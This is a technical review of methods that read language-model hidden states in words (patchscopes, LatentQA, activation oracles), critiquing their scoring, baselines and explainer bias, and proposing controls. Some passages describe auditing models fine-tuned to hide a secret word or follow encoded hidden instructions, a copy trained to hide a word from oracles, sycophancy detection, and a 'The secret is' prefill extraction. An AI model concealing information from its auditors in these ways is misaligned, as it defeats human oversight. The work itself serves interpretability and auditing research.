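A model can know that Microsoft created Visual Basic and that Satya Nadella runs Microsoft, yet fail to complete "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried to repair such failures by moving the intermediate answer to where the model needs it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Split the query by hand into "The current CEO of" and "the company that created Visual Basic Script".
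2. Run the description of the company without the rest of the query and save the hidden state at its last token, which should represent Microsoft.
3. Patch this state over "of" in "The current CEO of" and let the model continue for 20 tokens.

On Vicuna 13B, this method correctly answered 50 percent of the queries. The model alone correctly answered 19.57 percent, and 35.71 percent when the prompt began with "Let's think step by step."

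The comparison with step-by-step prompting is unsound. Step-by-step prompting requires the model to write out the intermediate answer first, and 20 tokens leave little room for that. The step-by-step score of 35.71 percent also does not fit the test set. The researchers started from 1,104 queries and kept the 46 for which the model could answer both steps separately. Scores of 50 percent and 19.57 percent correspond to 23 and 9 of these queries, but no whole number of them gives 35.71 percent. That score does match 5 of 14, 10 of 28 and 15 of 42, so it seems to come from a different number of queries, and the paper does not explain why.

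The 46 queries are also less varied than the example suggests. In 33 of them, the first step is to find the country a food comes from, and the second is to find that country's capital, largest city, language or currency. Only seven go from a product to its company to that company's CEO.

The scoring rule has the greatest effect, because it counted a query as solved if any combination of source and target layer produced the answer. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers, so the patchscope had 1,600 attempts at each query, while the model alone had one. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of naming the right answer by accident, and the attempts were independent, 1,600 attempts would solve about 80 percent of the queries. Neighbouring layers give similar outputs, so the attempts are far from independent and the real effect is smaller. But most of the answers are capitals, languages and other common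 names that a model might write for many reasons.

The successes followed a pattern that chance alone would not produce. Most came from target layers 6 to 16, and patching into a layer at or below the source layer worked better on average. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that patching into a later layer works less well because the model has already processed "The current CEO of" by then. They present the experiment as a proof of concept, not as an alternative to step-by-step prompting, and acknowledge that it requires knowing where the first step of each query ends.

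### When the intermediate answer appears

The repair depends on the model finding Microsoft when it reads the whole question. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used patchscopes to look for such intermediate answers, which they call bridge entities. They built 82,020 two-step queries from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed queries that a model could answer without the song's title or without the words "the performer of", since these need no intermediate step.

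They read hidden states at two positions, the end of the first step ("Imagine") and the last token ("is"), with nearly the same description prompt as in the entity experiment. They patched each state into every layer and sampled three continuations each time. If any continuation named the entity, they counted the source layer as encoding it. The table gives the share of queries in which some layer passed this test, followed by the average first layer to pass. The model answered "solved" queries correctly. For "failed" queries, it got both facts right separately but the combined question wrong.

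| Model (layers) | Bridge at "Imagine", solved | Bridge at "Imagine", failed | Answer at "is", solved | Answer at "is", failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, 8.9 | 41%, 9.1 | 73%, 16.2 | 47%, 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, 7.7 | 48%, 7.4 | 71%, 16.9 | 33%, 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46%, 8.9 | 46%, 11.9 | 74%, 13.5 | 40%, 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63%, 27.1 | 57%, 29.2 | 86%, 30.7 | 50%, 35.9 |
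| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, 5.4 | 78%, 4.9 | 80%, 14.1 | 65%, 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, 5.0 | 61%, 6.3 | 77%, 13.5 | 52%, 17.2 |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared on average before the answer. Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers identify Lennon, middle layers pass this information to the last token, and later layers retrieve his spouse. The logit lens did not detect most of the early readings.

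Their title comes from an explanation for the failures. If the model finds Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not store the fact about his spouse. The table gives this only moderate support. The bridge entity appeared later in failed queries for four of the six models and earlier for two, and the difference never exceeded three layers. Biran and colleagues also report that information generally reached the last token earlier in failed queries. One of their tests for this blocks attention between the two positions and checks whether the output changes. They counted an effect for solved queries only if the answer became wrong, but for failed queries they counted any change in the text. This looser criterion could make the effect appear earlier in failed queries.

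The layer averages depend on the scoring. Each one averages the first layer at which any of many attempts succeeded, so an accidental match in an early layer lowers it. In a 32-layer model, every source layer had 96 chances to produce the name. The averages also leave out queries in which the entity never appeared, so the figures for the bridge and for the answer come from partly different sets of queries. When the model answered a query incorrectly, the patchscope still produced the correct answer from the last token in 33 to 65 percent of cases. Either the models often had the right answer and did not output it, or many of these readings came from the large number of attempts and from lookups after the patch.

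Other work gives mixed support for this order of events. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained models on synthetic questions of up to four steps and found with probes that shallower layers handle the earlier steps. Random guessing would have been right only 1 percent of the time, so accidental matches are not a concern. However, the steps may be more neatly ordered across layers in models trained on one kind of question than in a general model.

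Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied the patchscope of Biran and colleagues to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using natural questions of two to four steps that the models answered correctly. In Llama 3, the final answer was readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity in 37 percent of two-step questions, 46 percent of three-step questions and 70 percent of four-step questions. They conclude that models do not generally work through the steps in order, and that early layers can recall likely final answers directly from the context.

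This result needs caution because accidental matches are most common in early layers. Liu and colleagues warn that states from these layers can produce near-random text containing common names, such as those of countries and cities. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Discarding the 90 percent of outputs least similar to the question reduced the gap from 1.4 layers to 0.2, but a second version of the filter reduced it only to 0.8. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity still appeared before the final answer on average, even on four-step questions.

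The causal test also fits the explanation poorly. Disturbing early states at the last tokens affected GPT-J's answers more than disturbing states at the subject did. In Llama 3, where the inversion is clearest, the effect at the last tokens was much weaker. A better check on the readings would be to search the same outputs for the answer to a different question of the same type. If that answer appears early about as often as the correct one, the inversion is an artefact.

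### From the best layers to fixed ones

Biran and colleagues also tested their explanation with back-patching, which copies a state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position of the same prompt. If the model identified Lennon too late, this passes the state again through layers that may store information about his spouse. For between 32 and 66 percent of the queries the model had answered incorrectly, back-patching with at least one pair of layers produced the correct answer.

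A 32-layer model has about 500 such pairs and an 80-layer model more than 3,000, so these figures are upper limits on what back-patching could achieve. Accuracy on the solved queries stayed at 100 percent, but this doesn't show whether back-patching does harm, because each query needed only one pair that left the answer intact. Biran and colleagues state that the method is not practical for answering questions, since only some pairs work and nobody knows in advance which ones. *Too Late to Recall* (2025), which studies failures of factual recall in models that take images as input, compares its own patching method with both back-patching and patching at randomly chosen positions.

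Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Patching*, kept the layers fixed, always copying states from layer 15 to layer 8 of Llama 2 7B, and trained a classifier to choose the positions. On 1,024 two-step questions from the MuSiQue dataset, accuracy rose from 18.45 to 23.63 percent, compared with 27.44 percent for step-by-step prompting. The gain is about 53 questions, or 6 percent of those the model had got wrong. Biran and colleagues, using the best pair of layers for each query, had corrected 41 to 42 percent of the same model's failures. The two studies used different questions, and Biran and colleagues counted only failures in which the model knew both facts, but the gap suggests how much choosing the layers for each query can add.

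The classifier contributed little to this result. It selected all but one or two positions per question, and the ones it left out were mostly start markers and full stops. Copying nearly all of layer 15 back to layer 8 amounts to running layers 9 to 15 twice, so the experiment mainly shows that a second pass through the middle layers helps somewhat. Jan and colleagues mention a comparison with random choices of position but give no figures for it. They also don't report separating the questions used to train the classifier from those used to test the method.

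The difference between the two ways of scoring is easy to state. Let $c_i(\ell, \ell^*)$ be 1 if patching from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell^*$ gives the right answer to question $i$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ questions,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\ell,\,\ell^*} c_i(\ell,\ell^*) \;\ge\; \max_{\ell,\,\ell^*} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(\ell,\ell^*)$$

The left side uses a pair of layers chosen separately for each question, which requires knowing the answer, while the right side uses one pair for all questions. If ten questions each succeed at only one pair, and no two share a pair, the left side is 100 percent and the right side is 10 percent. Even the right side is slightly too high if researchers choose the pair using the test questions.

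A fair comparison would fix the pair of layers beforehand, or choose it using questions outside the test. It would also fix the target prompt, the number and length of the continuations, and what counts as naming the answer. Every method would get the same questions and the same number of attempts, with enough tokens for step-by-step prompting to finish. Repeating the procedure with hidden states from unrelated questions would show how often it succeeds by chance.

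Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, come close to this standard in a related experiment on Ouro, a family of models that run the same stack of layers four times. They used artificial two-step questions with four possible answers. At the last position, they replaced the first pass's attention queries, the vectors that help determine which positions attention draws from, with those of the third pass. They fixed this setting before the first run. Among questions that the model got wrong after one pass and right after three, the replacement corrected 90 percent in the smaller model and 97 percent in the larger one. With queries from another question, the rates were 24 and 21 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. On natural questions, the effect was smaller and held up only in the larger model. Mu and Wang point out that the correction rates cover only questions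 the first pass got wrong, so they do not show whether the replacement would spoil answers that were already right.

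## Whether the explanation comes from the hidden state or the explaining model

A patchscope uses a language model to describe a hidden state, but the description may also draw on what that model learned in training. Suppose a prompt mentions a purple broccoli. A researcher patches the hidden state at "broccoli" into the position of "x" in "The color of x is green or purple?", and the model outputs "green". This answer is plausible because broccoli is usually green. If the hidden state encodes the colour from the prompt, however, the answer is a false reading of that state, based on the usual colour the model learned in training.

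In the France example, the knowledge that the later layers added agreed with the model's eventual answer. In the broccoli example, the added knowledge contradicts the text that produced the hidden state, so such cases can help test whether an explanation comes from the hidden state or the explaining model.

### The usual colour and the colour in the prompt

In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the explanation gives an object's usual attribute instead of the one in the hidden state. They took the names of everyday objects from an image dataset, counted how often each colour appears with each name in an open reconstruction of Llama's training text, and kept the two most frequent colours for each object. Objects for which a model, given no context, clearly preferred the more frequent colour formed the biased set. The rest formed the unbiased set.

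The source prompt always gave the less frequent colour, as in "Here is a purple broccoli". The target prompt listed both colours as options. The researchers repeated the placeholder to match the number of tokens in the object's name. They asked each question with the colours in both orders and averaged the results. Their score, the show rate, is the share of answers that give the colour from the source prompt.

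The experiment used the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 4B. In every model, the show rate was lower on the biased set than on the unbiased one, by 12 to 28 percent and by 19 percent on average. On biased objects it was between 23 and 48 percent. Always choosing the first colour offered, without using the hidden state or the object, would score 50 percent, so all four models did worse than that.

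The bias is somewhat related to the training text. In Llama 3.2 1B, the odds of a biased preference rose about ninefold with each one-standard-deviation increase in the frequency gap between the two colours. But frequency alone separated biased from unbiased objects poorly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.62 (0.5 is chance).

Even with this comparison, some errors could still come from the hidden state rather than the explaining run. A model may encode "purple" more weakly for an object that is nearly always green, and the answer "green" would then be closer to what the state encodes. Gong and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how strongly each layer favoured the prompt's colour, but they averaged the results over the dataset to choose a layer for patching.

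Their proposed correction, BALOR, runs a second prompt alongside the first. The second prompt contains the object's name in place of the patched placeholder, so the model can answer only from general knowledge. BALOR combines the logits of the two runs:

$$(1+\alpha)\,l(T) - \alpha\,l(T^*)$$

Here $T$ is the patched prompt, $T^*$ is the prompt with the name written out, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Let $m$ be the log-odds of purple against green in the patched run and $m^*$ the log-odds in the other run. The corrected log-odds are then

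$$m + \alpha(m - m^*)$$

Suppose the model gives purple log-odds of −3 when it reads "broccoli" and −1 when it receives the patched state. The patched state raises the log-odds of purple by 2, but the model still answers green, with purple at 27 percent. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected log-odds are −1 + 2 = 1, which puts purple at 73 percent.

The researchers also applied the method to gender, culture and age. For gender, the attributes might be "he" and "she" for an occupation. The table gives the show rate on biased cases before and after the correction, using the more stable of BALOR's two versions.

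| Model | Colour | Gender | Culture | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37% → 49% | 24% → 46% | 37% → 54% | 50% → 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39% → 72% | 3% → 60% | 36% → 58% | 50% → 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23% → 56% | 0% → 54% | 10% → 40% | 67% → 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48% → 73% | 35% → 76% | 46% → 74% | 57% → 78% |

Gong and colleagues describe the gain as up to 33 percent in relative terms, but that number matches the rise in percentage points for Llama 3 8B on colour, from 23.40 to 56.42 percent. The gains on colour are also the highest the researchers found while varying $\alpha$, so a user who has to fix $\alpha$ in advance should expect somewhat smaller gains. As an alternative, the researchers tried instructions to use only the given context, which helped in some cases and hurt in others.

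A larger problem is that the source prompt gave the less common attribute in every test, so a method that only makes the model less likely to give its usual answer would also score well. Suppose the source prompt is "Here is a broccoli", with no colour, and the transfer into another prompt weakens the model's association with green, perhaps through placeholder contamination. The patched log-odds could again be −1, and BALOR would again give purple a probability of 73 percent. The researchers would also need to test source prompts with the usual colour and with no colour to show that the corrected readings follow the hidden state.

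### What the input text alone can answer

An explanation can also be correct without revealing anything about the inspected model's own processing. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) calls information privileged if a researcher can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not through black-box access, such as prompting. The term comes from philosophy, where knowledge of an agent's state is privileged if others cannot observe that state directly. An explanation that only repeats or elaborates the input text conveys nothing privileged, because the researcher already has the text.

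The study tested patchscopes and latent interpretation tuning (LIT), which trains the explaining model and gives it the hidden states of every input token at one layer. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B each explained their own hidden states. The questions came from the dataset of subjects and attributes that Ghandeharioun and colleagues used. As a baseline, an ordinary copy of the model read the input text and the question, without access to the hidden states.

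For another baseline, Li and colleagues trained a model on 8.8 million web passages to recover an input from its hidden states at layer 15, then gave the recovered text and the question to an ordinary model. The table shows the share of correct answers for Llama. The patchscope and LIT figures are averages over source layers 1 to 15.

| Attribute | Patchscope | LIT | Input text only | Reconstructed text |
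|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 31% | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| Food's country | 21% | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| Athlete's position | 41% | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| Athlete's sport | 73% | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| Company of a product | 32% | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Star's constellation | 28% | 41% | 43% | 42% |
| Average | 38% | 64% | 64% | 64% |

LIT was significantly better than the text baseline on the two athlete tasks and significantly worse on food, and their averages were equal. On Ministral, the text baseline scored 68 percent, LIT 61 percent and patchscopes 27 percent. High scores on this dataset therefore cannot count as evidence of privileged information. LIT may still use the hidden states, because an explainer that reads the states and one that reads the text should agree when the text determines the answer and both models know the same facts.

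When the model received the states of all tokens, it reconstructed the text almost perfectly, scoring 95 on BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences on a scale up to 100. An explainer given every token's state can therefore recover the prompt and respond as if it had read it.

From a single hidden state, the best reconstruction scored only 13. Answers based on such reconstructions were still right about 31 percent of the time on average, compared with 38 percent for the patchscope. But the patchscope was given one attempt per target layer, as in the original attribute experiment. With one source layer and one target layer, it averaged about 10 percent and was less accurate than reconstruction on five of the six tasks.

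The single-state result is weaker evidence against patchscopes than it seems, because the reconstructions often changed the key words. One changed a phrase about moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005 into one about moving to the Emirates Stadium. Both are football grounds, so the state may have carried information about what kind of place Pizza Hut Park is, which its name does not state. The reconstructed text would then contain some of the inspected model's own knowledge. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely because they trained the reconstruction model to reproduce the exact text.

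Li and colleagues also had Ministral explain Llama's hidden states. In this setup, trained LIT explainers scored between 0 and 20 percent on the six tasks, but the researchers acknowledge that they may not have trained the explainers adequately.

### Scores that changed with the order of the runs

The patchscope scores in this study are also uncertain because they changed when Li and colleagues updated the code. The original version sent each combination of input and layer to a separate GPU, while the updated version ran the combinations one after another. With the update, Llama's average score rose from 38 to 49 percent, with gains of 6 to 14 points on each of the six tasks. On athletes' sports, the score rose from 73 to 86 percent, moving from slightly below the text baseline to clearly above it.

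Li and colleagues attribute the difference to non-determinism and conclude that patchscopes are often an inconsistent analysis tool, whereas trained explainers are more deterministic. They do not identify the cause. Each patched run should depend only on its own model, prompts and vector, so the order of the runs should make no difference. Small rounding differences between GPUs can change individual outputs, but they should turn some right answers wrong as well as the reverse. A rise on every task looks more like a systematic difference between the two versions of the code.

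The result is therefore a good reason to distrust the study's precise patchscope scores, but weak evidence that the method itself is unstable. The average of 49 percent is still well below the text baseline's 64 percent. Anyone who reports patchscope results can check for this problem by repeating a subset of runs in a different order, with random sampling switched off, and comparing the outputs one by one.

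### When the two models know different things

The text baseline cannot separate the inspected model's knowledge from the explainer's, because both start as the same model. Li and colleagues therefore invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They fine-tuned the inspected model on biographies of and interviews with these people, to teach it facts that were absent from the explainer's training data.

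The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the first, the attributes fit the names, so a person with a Portuguese name might come from Brazil. The second shuffles the attributes between people. The third uses invented names and attributes. Two further experiments, on a larger set of invented people, trained the explainer on the biographies too. The table averages the results for Llama over the six attributes.

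| Who has learned the biographies | Attributes | Patchscope | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected model only | Typical of the name | 23% | 33% |
| Inspected model only | Shuffled | 12% | 4% |
| Inspected model only | Invented | 0% | 0% |
| Both models | Invented, larger set | 35% | 24% |
| Explainer only | Invented, larger set | 37% | 27% |

LIT named the right country for 72 percent of people when the countries fitted their names, but for 3 percent after the countries were shuffled. The inspected model had learned the shuffled countries, but the explainer evidently based its answers on the names. Li and colleagues checked this by scoring the same answers against the original, unshuffled attributes, and the explainer scored higher. This is the same error as in the broccoli example, except that it involves facts the model learned in training rather than a colour from the prompt.

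The last two rows are the most direct evidence of explainer bias. An explainer that only translated hidden states should score zero when the inspected model has no information about the people. The tested explainer scored slightly higher in that case than when both models had the information. In these experiments, whether the inspected model had the facts made no visible difference to the explanations.

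The scores in these two rows are hard to interpret. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing would be right at least 10 percent of the time, and the patchscope had 32 attempts. A logistic probe on the inspected model's states averaged 25 percent, no better than LIT with an explainer that knew the biographies, so the hidden states may have contained little information for any method to find.

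The zeros in the third row have a similar weakness. To name an invented country, the explainer has to write a word it was not trained on, whereas the inspected model's later layers learned to write that word during fine-tuning. The state could therefore hold the right fact in a form that only the inspected model can put into words. The inspected model also may not retrieve a person's favourite drink until a prompt asks about it, in which case the fact is not yet in the state at the person's name. A score of zero shows that the explainer cannot report such facts, but not whether it had access to them.

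### Training the explainer

The main response to these problems is to train a model to read hidden states, because an ordinary language model has never learned to handle vectors from another run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this a key limitation of patchscopes, since the patch can push the model into internal states unlike any that occurred in training and distort the reading.

LatentQA, which Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced in 2024, treats the problem as supervised learning. Each training example consists of hidden states, a question and the correct answer. To produce one, the researchers ran a model on a prompt with a known instruction, saved the hidden states and paired them with a question and answer. In one example, the instruction was to show a touch of triumphant hubris in the next reply, the question was about the style of the assistant's replies,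 and the answer described a sense of self-assured victory. A commercial language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers. LIT, the method Li and colleagues tested, fine-tunes a model on these examples.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to explainers that should answer any question about a hidden state. Their prompt gives the number of the source layer, a row of placeholders and a question. After the explainer's second layer, they add a saved hidden state $v$ to the state $h$ of each placeholder:

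$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The added vector has the same norm as the state it is added to, so hidden states with different norms need no separate adjustment. Replacing $h$ outright, as in a patchscope, made the norms of the explainer's states grow excessively during training.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. The first is the LatentQA data. The second consists of seven classification tasks turned into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive. In the third, which needs no labels, the oracle receives the states of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write the tokens just before or after them. Training an oracle for Qwen3 8B took 10 hours on one H100 GPU.

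Because the oracle trains only on the original model's hidden states, researchers can test it on fine-tuned copies that contain information it has never seen. In the Taboo test, each of 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues took hidden states from prompts and replies that did not reveal the word, then asked the oracle for the word. The oracle was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed hidden instructions that it received in encoded form. The oracle identified the instructions in 59 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method of this kind.

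These results answer part of the objection. The secret word was in neither the text nor the oracle's training, so accuracy well above chance has to come from information in the hidden states. That information need not be privileged in the sense of Li and colleagues, however, because a researcher may be able to get it by prompting the model. On one of the three kinds of secret, a black-box method that starts a message with words such as "The secret is" and lets the model complete it did as well as or better than the oracle.

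Karvonen and colleagues also built their own version of the shuffled PersonaQA test, since the original was not public. In the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent for an untrained explainer to about 14 percent for a trained oracle. The test covered 100 people, and often only three to five shared a given attribute, so random guessing would be right roughly 3 to 5 percent of the time. The trained oracles evidently read some information from the hidden states, but they were still usually wrong. Accuracy was 35 percent with Claude Haiku 3.5, although the choice of training data made no measurable difference for that model.

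The low scores may partly reflect what the hidden states contain. The fine-tuned models gave the right attribute over 80 percent of the time when asked open questions, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the models may not encode these facts robustly in their hidden states.

### Guessing and text inversion in trained explainers

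Training can also teach an explainer to guess. When a hidden state does not contain the answer to a question, the explainer minimizes its loss by matching its predicted probabilities to how often each answer follows that question in the training data. It will then write the most common answer, and readers cannot tell from the text that the hidden state contributed nothing. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often answer even when confidence is low, because training did not teach them to express uncertainty.

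*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a 2026 critique, found this in practice when it tested the published oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks unlike those they were trained on. Many answers were too vague to be judged wrong, and when asked for detail, the oracles confidently made things up. Many apparent successes could be explained more simply by text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the text around a hidden state and answers from that. Most of the oracle's training consists of predicting nearby tokens, so text inversion is close to what it learned to do. An earlier version of the work, the post *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports some signal on tasks that resemble the training data.

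Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, accept much of this criticism and trace part of the problem to the LatentQA data. They argue that a hidden state often does not contain the answers to LatentQA's questions, so the data rewards guessing. To replace it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning into two parts and ask a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its hidden states.

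Bauer and colleagues also took hidden states from several layers, used text that the inspected model had written itself, and made the injected vector larger. On their benchmark, where chance performance scores zero, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.44; the new questions alone raised it to 0.31. The score for avoiding invented details rose from 69 to 85 percent. They nevertheless describe the gains in capability as marginal and say that the oracles still hallucinate frequently. Oracles trained further on narrow tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

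Their results also suggest that some earlier tests underestimated oracles. When detecting sycophancy from a model's reasoning, the original oracle was 50 percent accurate, which is chance, and mostly answered "No" whatever the state. But its preference for "No" over "Yes" was weaker when sycophancy was present, and using the strength of that preference to detect sycophancy gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.83. The oracle was reading the hidden state, but its strong default answer concealed this. Similarly, in the broccoli example, the patched state moves the model towards purple without changing its answer.

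In another test, the oracle had to explain why Qwen3 8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. It averaged 1.3 out of 5 when given the final token's hidden state and 2.1 when given the states of the last 50 tokens. Qwen3 8B itself scored lower than 2.1 when it read the full text and answered the same question. This comparison matters more than the increase from 1.3 to 2.1, which could have come from the oracle recovering more of the text from 50 states.

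Bauer and colleagues recommend sampling several answers and keeping only those on which most samples agree. In the Taboo test, a single answer was right 47 percent of the time in their setup. Requiring at least eight of ten samples to agree raised accuracy to 94 percent but kept only 19 percent of the cases, so the filter discarded more than half of the correct answers. It also works only against errors that vary from sample to sample, so it would not catch an explainer that outputs "green" every time because it strongly associates broccoli with green.

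An oracle may also depend on which model supplied the hidden states it was trained on. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles. It compares Qwen3 8B oracles trained in the same way, except that the hidden states come from either the original model or a copy that has already learned to hide a Taboo word. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on a clean model, but an auditor who has only the altered model cannot do this.

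### Controls for a verbal reading

The broccoli example illustrates four controls for testing a verbal reading. The first is an unpatched baseline, which should be run in two forms. Leaving "x" in the target prompt shows which answer the wording alone makes likely. Replacing "x" with "broccoli" shows how the explainer answers about broccoli without the patched hidden state. SelfIE's relevancy score uses only the first form, so it would give the false "green" a high score, as it did "Paris" for the France state. Only the second form shows that the explainer would answer "green" without the patch.

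A text-only baseline gives the explainer the source prompt instead of the hidden states and keeps the question, number of attempts and answer length the same. If it does as well as the hidden-state method, the test cannot show that the method finds anything beyond the text. An explainer that receives the states of many tokens should also beat a model that answers from text reconstructed from those states. Where the explainer and the inspected model differ in knowledge, as in PersonaQA, the text-only baseline shows how well the explainer can answer from associations between names and attributes.

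The third control uses source prompts that contradict common knowledge and matched prompts that do not. The researcher would run "Here is a purple broccoli", "Here is a green broccoli" and "Here is a broccoli" through the same patchscope. If it answers "purple" in 60 percent of runs on the first prompt and 5 percent on each of the others, the answer depends on the hidden state. If the rates are 60, 55 and 58 percent, the patchscope favours "purple" regardless of the source, so the 60 percent is not evidence that the hidden state encodes the colour. For yes-or-no questions, comparing the log-odds across prompts is more sensitive than comparing the answers, as the sycophancy result showed.

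These three controls can establish that the explanation depends on the hidden state. Testing whether the inspected model uses the same information requires a causal check on that model. Suppose its prompt is "Here is a purple broccoli. Its colour is" and it outputs "purple". The researcher replaces the state at "broccoli" with the one from the same prompt with "green" instead of "purple", then continues the run. If the output changes to "green", the model was using colour information stored at that position. If it stays "purple", the result is ambiguous, because the last token can also attend to the word "purple". Blocking attention from the last token to that word would remove this route.

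When the information is not in the prompt, as with a Taboo word, a researcher has no matching sentence to swap in, but can add or subtract the direction for the suspected word and see whether the model's hints change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats such steering as evidence of causal influence, but warns that it can affect several features at once or produce the expected behaviour in an unintended way. Making an equally large change along the direction for a different word shows how much of the effect is specific to the word the explainer named.
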